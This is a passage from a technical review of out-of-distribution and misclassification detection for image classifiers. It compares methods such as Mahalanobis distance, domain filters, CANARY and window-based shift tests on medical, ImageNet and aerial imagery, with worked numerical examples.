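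ZIO was also tested on other lung conditions, which are more similar to the known classes. Its AUROC was 0.98 and 0.97 on two sets of non-cancerous slides, but 0.87 on rare lung cancers. Differences in preparation may partly explain the first two figures, since the non-cancerous slides came from a different source from the cancers. In another experiment, the known classes were seven rare brain tumours and the OOD slides covered 118 other types. FPR@95 was 28% with TITAN and 71% with CONCH, possibly because the small patches CONCH encodes lack the wider context needed to tell similar tumours apart.

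ZIO beat 40 other detectors on average in the lung tests. Kahya and colleagues attribute this to their method, because every detector started from the same encoder vectors. However, for the other detectors they first trained a ResNet-18 on those vectors to distinguish the two lung cancers. A Mahalanobis distance computed on that classifier's features could miss differences that the encoder represented but the classifier discarded. A fairer comparison would apply the Mahalanobis distance directly to the encoder's vectors.

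### New classes within a familiar domain

On Yang and colleagues' eight single-domain datasets, the Mahalanobis monitor on DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, reliably detected images from unrelated collections but not images from withheld classes of the same dataset, such as an unfamiliar type of kidney tissue. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated images, it also flagged 1.09% of ordinary images. Catching 95% of the withheld-class images raised that figure to 81.21%. The AUROC was 0.996 for unrelated images and 0.623 for withheld classes.

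The paper's explanation that DINOv2's features have no structure separating the classes is a little too strong, since an AUROC of 0.623 is better than guessing. More likely, the differences between classes are small compared with the variation among ordinary images. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among images of familiar tissue, chest X-rays lie about 20 units from the average tissue image, and images of a new tissue type are centred only 1 unit away, with the same spread. A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar tissue would then flag every X-ray but only about 17% of the new tissue.

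A task model can do better because its training pulls images of the same class together. If it reduced the standard deviation to 0.2 and kept the distance of 1 unit, the new tissue would be centred five standard deviations away and the monitor would flag nearly all of it. But this works only if the new tissue differs in a way the task model learned to represent. In practice the benefit was small. With a ResNet-50 trained on the known classes, the Mahalanobis monitor still had to flag 70.1% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the withheld classes.

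This is consistent with DINOv3's good near-OOD results. General-purpose encoders learn from photographs where everyday objects like those in ImageNet and CIFAR are common, so their features probably already separate many of the classes in those datasets. The features are much less likely to separate types of kidney tissue. The pathology encoders had learned from text about tissue, which may be why they could distinguish many diagnoses.

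### A domain filter before the usual detector

Since the encoder and the task model fail on different images, one remedy is to use both. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues place a domain filter in front of the usual detector. The filter measures each image's distance to its 50th-nearest training image in DINOv2's feature space, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images fall within. The usual detector, which works on the task model's features or logits, then judges the images that pass.

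The table gives the average false-alarm rates at which each method catches 95% of the OOD images, for a ResNet-50 on ten single-domain datasets.

| Detector | Unrelated collections | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 kNN alone | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| ReAct | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Filter, then ReAct | 4.1% | 72.3% |
| kNN | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Filter, then kNN | 2.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |
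| Filter, then Mahalanobis | 11.8% | 60.0% |

The filter solves most of the problem with unrelated datasets but barely changes the results on held-out classes. The small gain for the Mahalanobis distance is odd, because all three combinations apply the same filter first. The way the two stages' scores are merged may explain it.

The filter also helped with images that a hospital could receive by mistake. When ReAct was used to detect chest X-rays given to a colon-tissue model, its false-alarm rate was 41.0%, and the filter reduced it to 0.4%. The study didn't include images from a new scanner of the same type, which would be a harder test.

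An eleventh dataset, Rock, shows how outliers in the training data can weaken the filter. It contains photographs of rocks, but also images such as one of a marble countertop. Covering 99% of the training images required a distance threshold of about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, which let many unrelated images through. With kNN as the second stage, the false-alarm rate was 52.5%. Covering only 98% of the training images reduced it to 27.9%.

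This adjustment causes false alarms because the filter rejects any ordinary image outside the threshold, regardless of the second detector's score. With 99% coverage, about 1% of ordinary images trigger an alarm, or roughly 93 of the 9,266 cases in the London deployment. With 98% coverage, the number doubles. Removing strange images from the reference set before choosing the threshold might avoid the trade-off, but only if the operator doesn't expect to see such images in use.

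### Teacher-guided training

The other remedy changes the task model so that its own features retain more information about the domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* calls this method teacher-guided training. The teacher, DINOv2, supplies a target vector for each training image, and the task model learns to predict that vector as well as the correct label.

The target should describe the domain without repeating the label. The method therefore computes the teacher's average vector for each class and removes the directions in which these averages differ:

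$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x) - \mu)$$

Here u(x) is the teacher's feature vector, μ is its average over all training images, and P_cls projects onto the directions that separate the class averages. If the teacher had two features and the class averages differed only in the first, an image whose feature vector differed from μ by (3, 2) would have the target (0, 2).

A small extra network h predicts this target from the task model's feature vector z. The training loss becomes

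$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \big[ 1 - \cos(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x)) \big]$$

where L_label is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second task. The second term is zero when the prediction points in the same direction as the target. After training, the developers discard the teacher and h, so the deployed model runs as fast as before.

The table gives average false-alarm rates for a ResNet-50 on the eight datasets, before and after the change in training.

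| Score | Unrelated collections | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% → 15.7% | 70.1% → 60.7% |
| kNN | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |
| MSP | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |

For unrelated collections, the three scores that use feature distance improved by 11 to 12 points, though the paper's text gives 12.9 points for kNN. The features also became more varied, as expected under domain-sensitivity collapse, with their effective rank rising from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses.

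Classification accuracy improved on average. Most losses were within 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. The gains were much smaller when the task model was a fine-tuned DINOv2, where the Mahalanobis rate for unrelated collections fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the same design and starting weights as the task model adds little new information.

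The domain filter works better than teacher-guided training on unrelated images, and a hospital can add it without changing a product it has bought. Teacher-guided training requires access to the task model, which then needs testing again before use. However, it also improves detection of withheld classes, which the filter does not, though its lowest false-alarm rate with a ResNet-50 was still 59.1%.

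## Unfamiliar images and wrong answers are different targets

The false-alarm rates in the previous section measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar images, but a hospital deciding whether to act on a diagnosis needs to know whether the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the hospital replaces some of its scanners and its network then classifies 1,000 scans, with the following invented results.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
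|---|---|---|
| Familiar (old scanner) | 850 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar (new scanner) | 60 | 40 |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects all 100 scans from the new scanner. It catches 40 of the model's 90 errors and misses the other 50, and it also discards 60 correct answers. A perfect failure detector rejects all 90 errors but accepts the 60 scans from the new scanner that the model got right. Counting ties as half, the OOD detector's AUROC is only 0.69 for detecting errors, and the failure detector's is 0.67 for detecting scans from the new scanner.

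The two targets overlap more under semantic shift, because any label the classifier gives an image from a new class is wrong. If all 100 unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect OOD detector would have an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting errors. It would still miss the 50 errors on familiar images.

A change in training can make a network better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at detecting its own wrong answers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two small ResNets on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but its confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from errors on familiar images.

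### The risk-coverage curve

A failure detector ranks predictions from most to least trusted, and the operator accepts them from the top down. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here are five predictions in order of trust.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Latest answer | Selective risk |
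|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | right | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | right | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 0.40 |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average of the selective risks:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where R_k is the risk after accepting k of the N predictions. In the example it is 0.197, and lower is better.

AURC penalises confident errors more than AUROC does. Ranked from most to least confident, the predictions "right, wrong, right, right, wrong" and "right, right, wrong, wrong, right" both have an AUROC of 0.67, but their AURCs are 0.297 and 0.247. The first ranking is worse because an operator who accepts only the two most confident predictions accepts an error.

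AURC also depends on the network's accuracy. With two errors in five predictions, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.13. Shin and Kim therefore subtract this best possible value, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.067 in the example. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) also divides the excess by the gap between the AURCs of a perfect and a random ranking. The result is 0.25, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

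### Confidence leads when the target is errors

Heng and Soh give a theoretical reason why confidence is hard to beat at finding errors. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c and p_w are the densities of images the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. If every image's MSP equals the probability that the network classifies it correctly, the MSP ranks images in the same order as this ratio, and no other score can do better. This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns only averages and doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

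Experiments suggest that the MSP is close enough to this ideal to lead on familiar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on four sets of small photographs. They grouped the OOD collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. They tested error detection separately from OOD detection. The OOD tests used only correctly classified ID images, so a score got no credit for flagging ordinary errors. The table gives the scores that were most often among the best.

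| Target | VGG-13 (convolutional network) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | MSP and other probability scores | MSP and other probability scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent family |
| Mid-OOD | Energy, scores using class averages or boundaries | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far-OOD | Scores using class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Mainly residual scores, including ViM |

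Only the first row has the same winner for both networks. The differences in the other rows may not be due to architecture, because the team trained the VGG-13 from scratch but fine-tuned a pretrained ViT.

They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from the geometry of its training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. Using rules learned on VGG-13, they recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. The best-performing score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single fixed score did. Random shortlists of the same size came 30% to 61% closer, so part of the gain comes from having eight chances instead of one. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the recommendations were no better than random shortlists.

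### Why most feature distances add little to confidence

Shin and Kim tested whether feature distance can detect what the MSP misses in its orthogonal blind spot. They ran each of five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of objects). They call each of the 385 combinations of network and test set a shift cell. The target was the network's errors, not the shift. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the networks and includes results for Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY.

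| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| kNN | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| ViM | 0.7069 | 0.7761 | 0.7538 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, so the images the network got wrong tended to lie closer to a class mean than those it got right. That is an extreme case, but on the other four networks the distance's average score was about 0.73 to 0.81, still below the MSP's.

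A weak signal can help when combined with a strong one, but only if it adds information. Shin and Kim argue that most feature distances mainly measure how well an image fits one class and not the others, which the MSP already reflects, and they call this conditional redundancy. The two-feature network from the section on feature distance is an example. Its head uses only h₁, so the MSP determines how far h₁ lies from the decision boundary and therefore from the nearest class mean. The Mahalanobis distance adds only the contribution of h₂, which helps only if unusual values of h₂ correlate with wrong answers.

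The main evidence comes from comparing distances to all the training images with distances to only those of the predicted class. When each distance was used alone on ViT-B/16, the class-specific one scored 5.6 points higher in AUROC. Combining each with the MSP shrank that advantage to about 0.2 points on every network. The class-specific distance was still worth using, because on ImageNet-A it improved on the MSP for every network, while the distance to all training images made the ranking worse on ViT-B/16.

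### CANARY step by step

CANARY combines the MSP with a distance measured mostly outside the directions that separate the classes.

1. The developers collect the feature vectors of all training images that the network classifies correctly. They find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most and remove them, leaving a residual. On ViT-B/16 the residual has 256 of the original 768 dimensions.
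2. For a new image, the monitor measures the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance to a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. It converts the MSP to a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a low value of either is suspicious.
4. It combines the two percentiles with a weight w:

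$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

If w is 0.8, an image with percentiles of 0.5 for confidence and 0.9 for distance scores −0.58. An image with percentiles of 0.6 for confidence and 0.02 for distance scores −1.19, so the monitor rates it as less reliable even though the network's confidence is higher.

The developers choose the weight w using labelled validation images from the training distribution, so they need no examples of shift. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4. At 0.95, the distance has little influence. An image with the highest possible confidence percentile and a residual more unusual than those of 99.9% of the validation images would rank about the same as one with an ordinary residual and a confidence percentile of 0.70.

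The first step, removing directions, may be unnecessary for accuracy, though it does make the stored vectors smaller. When Shin and Kim removed between none and 90% of the directions, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. A class-specific neighbour distance on the full feature vector therefore works about as well. They explain that the combination makes the redundant directions harmless. That explanation fits conditional redundancy but contradicts their stronger claim that a detector has to remove those directions to add anything.

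CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 cells by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. The cells are far from independent, though, because 75 of the 77 test sets for each network are corrupted versions of the same photographs. The gains were small. On ViT-B/16 the average AUROC rose by 0.0008, so the monitor correctly ordered 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers, compared with 88 more on EfficientNet-B4.

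The gains tended to be larger for networks whose MSP ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning had validation AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865, and CANARY improved their rankings under shift by 0.08 and 0.42 points, respectively. An operator can measure validation AUROC before deployment to judge whether the extra signal is worth adding.

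Other scores sometimes did better than CANARY. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a score that measures distance to the boundaries between classes reached 0.801 and 0.800, compared with 0.796 and 0.788 for CANARY. But the same score was as much as 0.066 below the MSP in some ImageNet tests, so CANARY is the safer choice when nobody can check which score works better.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an error if the shifted image is typical of the wrong class in every respect. Both the confidence and the residual would then look normal. Bungert and colleagues may have found an example in malignant skin lesions whose features lay deep among those of benign ones.

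### A distance that made the ranking worse

Combining confidence with a distance can also worsen error detection. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested how well several scores ranked its 708 errors on the 10,000 test images. The distance was the straight-line distance to the average feature vector of the predicted class, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Logistic regression combined the signals.

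| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance did the most harm among the most trusted predictions. At 90% coverage, however, the combination accepted almost the same number of errors with distance (286) as without it (282).

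Redundancy doesn't fully explain this result. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so distance contained different information, but much of it may have been unrelated to errors. Gogulapati also suggests that because most confidences fell in a narrow range near 1, even modest noise from the distance could change their order. Logistic regression is also fitted to produce accurate probabilities, not the best ranking, and there were only 76 errors to fit it on. CANARY avoids some of these problems by using percentiles and a weight chosen to maximise AUROC. Gogulapati did not test any of these explanations.

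A poorer ranking also makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati used labelled calibration images to find thresholds at which, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the one on the three-signal score accepted 80.6%. With only 250, the entropy threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the distance or the three-signal score met the requirement.

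Despite its name, ShiftGuard includes no test under shift. Its results come from one dataset and one training run, and they use a cruder distance than Mahalanobis. They are a reason not to assume that an extra signal can only help. The guarantee holds only for images from the same source as the calibration images, so it would not have covered the hospital's new scanner.

### Measuring distance to past mistakes

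Distance is better at finding errors if it compares the image with both right and wrong answers. Heng and Soh divide the training images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and fit class means and a covariance to each group. Their score is the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances:

$$s(h) = d_w^2(h) - d_c^2(h)$$

Here d_c is the distance to the nearest class mean of the correctly classified images, and d_w is the same for the misclassified ones. A high score means the image resembles the correctly classified images more than the misclassified ones.

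Suppose the past mistakes in the two-feature network cluster around the decision boundary at (0, 0), with the same spread as the correct answers. The vector (0.1, 0) then scores −3.6, which marks it as a likely error. The ordinary vector (2, 0.1) and the shifted vector (2, 1) both score 4, because the contribution of h₂ cancels. The score is therefore a failure detector and not an OOD detector, since the new scanner's texture doesn't affect it unless past mistakes also had an unusual texture.

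Heng and Soh tested it on ImageNet mixed with shifted versions such as sketches and corrupted photographs. They also tested the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits. The table gives normalized AURC, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, for two models. EVA is a network trained with labels, and the CLIP model classifies images by comparing them with class names.

| Score | EVA | CLIP |
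|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.284 | 0.619 |
| Difference of Mahalanobis distances | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Logit margin | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Difference plus logit margin | 0.157 | 0.193 |

Including the mistakes made the Mahalanobis distance much better at ranking errors. But the logit margin did slightly better, and it needs no stored data and almost no computation. For EVA, however, the distance beat the margin by 0.015, a small gain like CANARY's. Shin and Kim did not include the margin among their 19 baselines, so it is unclear whether CANARY would beat it.

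The method needs enough misclassified training images to describe the network's mistakes. A network that classifies almost all its training images correctly leaves few of these, so a hospital might have to use labelled validation images instead.

### Combined scores for unfamiliar images

If the target is unfamiliar images, feature distance has more to contribute. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of confidence scores appeared earlier, designed CORE for this purpose. It splits the feature vector z into a part along the head's weights for the predicted class and a perpendicular residual z_⊥. In training images of the same class, the residuals tend to point in a similar direction. CORE measures how closely the residual of a new image follows the average direction μ_⊥ for its predicted class:

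$$S_{\text{mem}} = \cos(z_\perp, \mu_\perp)$$

It then standardises this score and the negated energy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on training data, and adds them. A low total suggests an OOD image. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the directions on ImageNet.

Over five combinations of network and training set, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849 for detecting OOD images, compared with 0.806 for energy alone and 0.813 for the residual alone. It was the best of 17 scores on each of the three ImageNet networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a combination of Mahalanobis and kNN distances reached 0.877, compared with 0.821 for CORE, but the same combination fell to 0.712 on an ImageNet transformer.

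Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's reliability to the right angle between the two parts, which they expect to make the signals fail in different cases. But the residual is perpendicular only to the weights of the predicted class, so it can still affect the other logits and therefore the energy. In the two cases they plotted, the signals had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40, which are low enough to be useful but mean the signals are not independent.

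Li and colleagues tested a simpler combination, the sum of the normalized MSP and Mahalanobis scores. For some networks, the sum beat both individual scores on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM was not consistently better either. Both signals come from the same feature vector, so neither can help if the network gives dogs the features of cats. CORE's encouraging average is compatible with this, because a method can improve on most datasets and still fail on images that the features do not separate. None of these OOD results shows that a combined score is better at finding errors.

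### Rejecting on either alarm or adding the scores

An operator with two signals can set a threshold on each and reject any image that crosses either one, or add the scores and set one threshold on the total.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for an operator who wants to reject both errors and OOD images. Let r(x) be the probability that the network is wrong about x if x is an ID image, and π the share of OOD images. An error on an ID image costs 1, rejecting an ID image costs a, accepting an OOD image costs b, and rejecting an OOD image costs nothing. Comparing the expected cost of accepting x with that of rejecting it shows that the operator should reject x if

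$$r(x) + b \, \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \, \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > a$$

The best rule therefore adds an error score to an OOD score. According to *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), this rule becomes a threshold on confidence if only errors matter and a threshold on the density ratio if only OOD images matter.

Suppose 10% of images are OOD, a is 0.2 and b is 1. If an image has a 15% chance of error and is equally probable under both distributions, its total is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26. This is above 0.2, so the operator should reject the image. Separate thresholds of 0.2 on the two terms would accept it. Neither term can be negative, so the total is above 0.2 whenever either term is. With these ideal quantities, a threshold on the total therefore rejects every image that the separate thresholds reject, as well as images whose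 terms are each below 0.2 but add up to more.

Yang and colleagues say that CORE's sum flags an image if either signal is abnormal, but standardised scores can cancel. If the energy signal is three standard deviations on the normal side and the residual is three on the abnormal side, they add up to zero. Taking the lower, more abnormal score would come closer to their description. They tested a smooth version of this, but on their benchmarks it did slightly worse than the sum, with an average AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.849.

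Franc and colleagues showed the benefit of adding the density ratio and the error score in a test on synthetic data, which required accepting at least 70% of ID images and at most 20% of OOD images. When images were selected by the density ratio alone, the network was wrong on 15.7% of the accepted ID images. The weighted sum reduced this to 13.3%. The error score alone could not meet the limits. Choosing the weight is harder in practice, because it depends on how common OOD images are and the sum needs a model of p_out.

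Using a separate threshold for each score avoids having to put the scores on a common scale. Li, Sha and colleagues paired the MSP with various OOD scores in this way. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, adding the best second score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 with far-OOD images, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 with near-OOD images. F1 could not fall in this comparison, because they used the best pair of thresholds for the test images and allowed pairs that ignore the second score.

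A fairer test used thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and applied them to handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with the MSP alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both. The second signal still helped, but thresholds fitted to the digits would have raised F1 to 31.9, so not knowing which images to expect reduced F1 by more than the second signal increased it.

This measure counts every accepted OOD image as a mistake, which is appropriate for a new class but not for a new scanner. In the hospital example, it would penalise the system for accepting the 60 images it classified correctly. A hospital that wants to keep those answers should add the scores, give confidence most of the weight and choose the weight on labelled images, as CANARY does.

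A hospital that wants a radiologist to review every scan from an unfamiliar machine should use separate thresholds. This rejects more images, as Anthony and Kamnitsas found when they applied two monitors in turn. If each threshold rejects 5% of ordinary images and the alarms are independent, together they reject 9.75%. In the London deployment, that would be about 900 of the 9,266 cases, compared with 460 for a single threshold. However, the staff can see which signal raised each alarm, so they can send a low-confidence scan to a second reader and an unusual one to whoever maintains the scanner.

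## Testing a stream of images instead of one

The signals described so far are computed for each image separately, so when shifted images are rare, a weak signal produces mostly false alarms. In Su and colleagues' experiments, an MSP threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images flagged at most 16% of shifted ones. If a hospital received 10,000 images, 100 of them shifted, such a threshold would flag about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images and at most 16 of the shifted ones, so at most about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

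The same threshold works well on a window of recent images if the whole window has shifted. It should flag about 10 of 200 ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 3.1. It flags about 32 of 200 shifted images, which is seven standard deviations above the expected 10. The excess grows in proportion to the number of images, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A window of 50 therefore still gives an excess of 3.6 standard deviations.

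A window helps much less if only some of its images have shifted. With 20 shifted images among the 200, the expected number of flags is 12.2, well within the usual variation.

A window-level test compares a window of recent images with a reference set from the training distribution. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

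### How the tests compare two sets of images

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs one number per image, such as the confidence. For every possible threshold s, it computes the share of images that score at or below s in each set, and it takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_s \big| F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s) \big|$$

In the example, the gap at the alarm threshold is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. With 200 new images and a very large reference set, D has to exceed about 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level. The difference of seven standard deviations in a simple count is therefore only just significant in the KS test, unless the gap is larger at another threshold. The KS test is less sensitive here because it has to allow for chance gaps at every threshold, and these are largest in the middle of the distribution. But the operator doesn't need to guess which threshold will matter, and the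 test also responds to shifts that raise confidence.

If there are several numbers per image, such as ten class probabilities, the monitor can run a separate KS test on each number. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at most 5%, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, the monitor raises an alarm if any p-value is below 0.5%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones:

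$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \overline{k}(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{ref}, \text{new})$$

Each bar stands for an average over pairs of different images. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. To get a p-value, the monitor pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original one.

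The classifier two-sample test trains a new network to tell reference images from recent ones, using half of each set, and tests it on the rest. If the network beats guessing, the sets differ. With 100 test images, half from each set, it must classify at least 61 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The operator can also look at the images the network most confidently assigned to the recent set. However, each new window requires training another network, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical for continuous monitoring.

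MMD and the classifier test work on pixels, feature vectors or class probabilities. For predicted labels, the usual choice is a chi-squared test, which compares how many images the model assigned to each class in the two sets.

### Which combination detects most

Class probabilities performed best in an early comparison. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) simulated shifts on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, making adversarial changes and removing images of one class. The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that each combination detected at the 5% level.

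| Input and test | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| Predicted labels, chi-squared | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pixels, KS | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained encoder, MMD | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.61 | – |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

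Using class probabilities in this way is known as black-box shift detection, because it needs only the model's outputs. It did best on average at every sample size from 50 upwards, but its detection rate varied widely with the type and strength of the shift and the share of images affected. With 200 images, it detected 67% of the strongest noise shifts, 13% of the medium ones and 7% of the cases where images of one class were missing. It detected 70% of shifts that affected every image and 28% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

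With enough images, these tests detect differences that nobody had noticed. They flagged a difference between the standard MNIST training and test sets, though the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

The ranking does not hold for every shift. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the share of women among patients in two sets of chest X-rays, a KS test on the model's class probabilities detected less than 5% of the changes. A patient's sex has little to do with whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, so it hardly affects those probabilities. MMD on feature vectors from encoders trained without labels detected 85% of the changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

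A later method, from *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023), extracts more information from confidence by measuring how many images pass each of ten confidence thresholds. The confidence score is one minus the entropy. The method sets each threshold using ordinary images so that, with high probability, at least a certain share of such images will pass. For a new window, the detector averages the shortfalls below these guaranteed shares and tests whether the average is above zero.

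They tested it on ImageNet with shifts such as noise, rotation and unfamiliar objects. The table gives AUROCs for separating ordinary from shifted windows with a ResNet-50.

| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten confidence thresholds | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Class probabilities, KS | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Feature vectors, MMD | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
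| Average entropy, t-test | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first and last rows use the same signal, so the gain comes from comparing its distribution at ten points instead of its average. The new detector was still unreliable on small windows. With the alarm threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary windows, it missed 84% of shifted windows of 10 images and 17% of shifted windows of 50.

The detector is also fast because it stores only ten thresholds and their guaranteed shares. With a million reference images, it took about 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 97 seconds for the KS test. But its p-values need checking before use, because the calculation treats the ten results from each image as independent, and AUROC doesn't measure whether a nominal 5% level gives 5% false alarms. The basic version also counts only shortfalls, so it misses shifts that raise confidence, though the paper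 describes another version with upper limits.

### Waiting for the window to fill

A larger window of images detects weaker shifts but takes longer to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) examined this problem for drones in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on the same kinds of scene from two other collections. On one of those two collections, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

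For this shift, the per-image AUROC was 0.724 for the MSP and 0.773 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their FPR@95 values were 83% and 85%, so neither would be a practical alarm for single images. The Mahalanobis distance took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the MSP.

Almansour and Tonguz then applied four window tests from each of two software libraries to the feature vectors, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The KS test was in both libraries, and MMD was in one. Larger windows generally improved detection, but much more for some tests than for others. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap, did well with only 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which also measures the difference between two distributions, had a low detection rate with small windows.

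Even 16 images can be enough to detect a shift, because averaging their scores reduces the noise. If the scores of ordinary and shifted images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.724 means that their averages are about 0.84 standard deviations apart. The average of 16 scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference is about 3.4 of that average's standard deviations.

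The study measured how long each test took to compute, but not how long the images took to collect. Collection time depends on the application and can far exceed computation times of milliseconds. A drone that classifies one image per second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest window and 64 to fill the largest. If windows of 64 images don't overlap and the shift starts just after one begins, the first window containing only shifted images is complete about two minutes later.

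The study reports how often the tests flagged shifted windows, but not how often they flagged ordinary ones. A test that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate, so the results don't show which test is best.

### When only the class frequencies change

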